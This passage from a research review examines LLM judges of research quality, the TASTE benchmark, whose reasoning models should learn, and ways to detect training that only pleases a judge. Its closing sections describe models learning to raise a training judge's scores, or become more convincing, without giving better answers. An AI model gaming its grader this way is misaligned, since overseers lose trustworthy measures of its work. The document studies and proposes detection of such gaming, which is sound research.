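| Which is more exciting? | 21 | 4 | 1 |
| Which is more feasible? | 8 | 16 | 2 |
| Which would be more effective? | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| Which is better overall? | 13 | 10 | 3 |

The judge preferred the untested rewrite overall in ten of the 26 pairs. These may not all be mistakes, because nobody knows how the rewrites would have turned out. But the judge also tended to rate the rewrites as more feasible, even though the researchers had shown their own versions were feasible by carrying them out. The rewrites were also longer, averaging 641 words against 504, which may have influenced the judge.

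Letting a judge search the literature did not solve the problem. Its preference for the researchers' version on novelty fell from 19–3 to 13–9. The researchers' specific claims often matched other recent work, while some of the rewrites' claims were too vague to match anything, and the judge treated these as if they had passed the check.

### Can models recognise good research?

*TASTE*, the test by Baig and colleagues, compares judges' choices with experts' opinions instead of with what researchers went on to do. Its best model agreed with the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for people. The 60% is uncertain because it comes from only 92 pairs. The model chose correctly on about 55 of them, while guessing would get 46 right on average, and often five more or fewer. Luck also probably raised the 60% somewhat, since it was the highest of several models' scores.

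In November 2026, Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*). Two scored near chance and one scored below it, so developers cannot assume that skill at judging research will improve along with a model's other abilities. The rerun used too few pairs to show that models are getting worse at it.

A developer could train a model on the experts' choices, but the experts may be wrong. When people turned research ideas into real projects, the ideas that reviewers had rated highest lost their advantage. A judge that agreed perfectly with the experts on TASTE might therefore repeat their mistakes.

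### Whose reasoning should a model learn?

*Position: We Need Practical AI Alignment Methods that Mirror Human Reasoning* (2026), a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, argues that models should reason like the people who use them, and that this matters most for high-stakes decisions. It calls the goal cognitive alignment, meaning that a system reasons similarly to its users and faithfully tells them how it reasoned. The paper reviews evidence that cognitive alignment makes systems easier to understand and more trustworthy. In its survey, many users called such alignment "essential" when an AI's reasons mattered to them.

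A doctor who weighs the risks of a treatment in a certain order could more easily check a system that uses the same order than one that combines thousands of statistical patterns. She could also see where the first system departed from her judgement. This is close to the original argument for reasoning steps that people endorse.

But users reason in different ways, and some of them reason badly. Someone who decides to take iron because a friend felt better after taking it may find a system that reasons from anecdotes very easy to follow. The paper's goal is for people to be "both willing and justified to rely" on AI, and a system that reasons as they do can make them more willing to rely on it without making them more justified. A specialist's reasoning would often be better, but the user might not be able to follow it.

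Developers have mostly avoided choosing between users and experts by having language models write the reasoning, as in REER, CogFlow and the traces for conflicting sources. This is cheap and can work well, but the reasoning reflects the biases and gaps of the models that write it. For example, a model trained on R1's account of how Carlos thinks learns R1's version of human reasoning.

One compromise is to let experts decide which steps a system should take and users decide what matters to them. In the iron example, a specialist could set the standard for accepting a trial, and the woman asking could say how much she minds side effects. This division makes sense when facts and values are easy to separate, but it is less clear who should decide how much weight to give weak evidence of a serious harm.

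### Going beyond the teachers

Several of these methods also limit how far a model can surpass its source. Under RARO, the critic could easily tell a noticeably better answer from the expert's, so the model would lose reward for writing it. A rubric based on a reference answer may give no credit for an important point that the reference missed. REER can only reconstruct reasoning for texts that already exist.

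The 2018 proposal's answer to this problem is to take more steps. The traces for conflicting sources suit that approach because a model could apply the same checks to 1,000 documents as to five. But if the reviewers' standard for accepting a document were wrong, the model would apply it to all 1,000.

Research Progress Graphs suggest experiments as another source of improvement. Researchers can improve on their first judgement when an experiment contradicts it, and the graph records both the result and what they changed in response. A model that learned these steps might learn how to respond when it is wrong, as well as which ideas people liked. It would still need new results to respond to, and these are slow or expensive to get for many open-ended questions.

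### Improvement or persuasion?

If a model's answers go beyond what its judges understand, a rising score may mean that the answers are better or only that they are more convincing. In one of Li and Chen's cases, researchers built a simulated patient for training therapists and guided it with clinicians' notes. Experts found it more realistic than plain GPT-4 in the same role, but language models acting as judges preferred plain GPT-4.

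Researchers can check for this problem with a separate judge that isn't used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) uses a stronger judge from a different model family to regrade the model's answers every 20 training steps, on questions unlike those in training. If the training judge's scores rise while the stronger judge's scores fall, the model is probably learning to raise the training judge's scores without giving better answers.

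Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how much less likely it was to write those answers without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. During training, it closely tracked the panel's scores, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. When the training judge was weak, the gap stopped shrinking at about the time the panel's scores stopped improving. But the gap measures only how well the model has learned the rubric, so it can't be used to detect a rubric that rewards the wrong things.

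To find that kind of fault, someone has to judge the answers by a different standard. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* used physicians' criteria, which exposed a decline that the ordinary score had hidden. Physicians can write such criteria because they have seen what happens to feverish babies who get help too late. Nobody has comparable experience for judging a forecast about a policy in thirty years, so a second group of judges may find the same arguments persuasive as the first.
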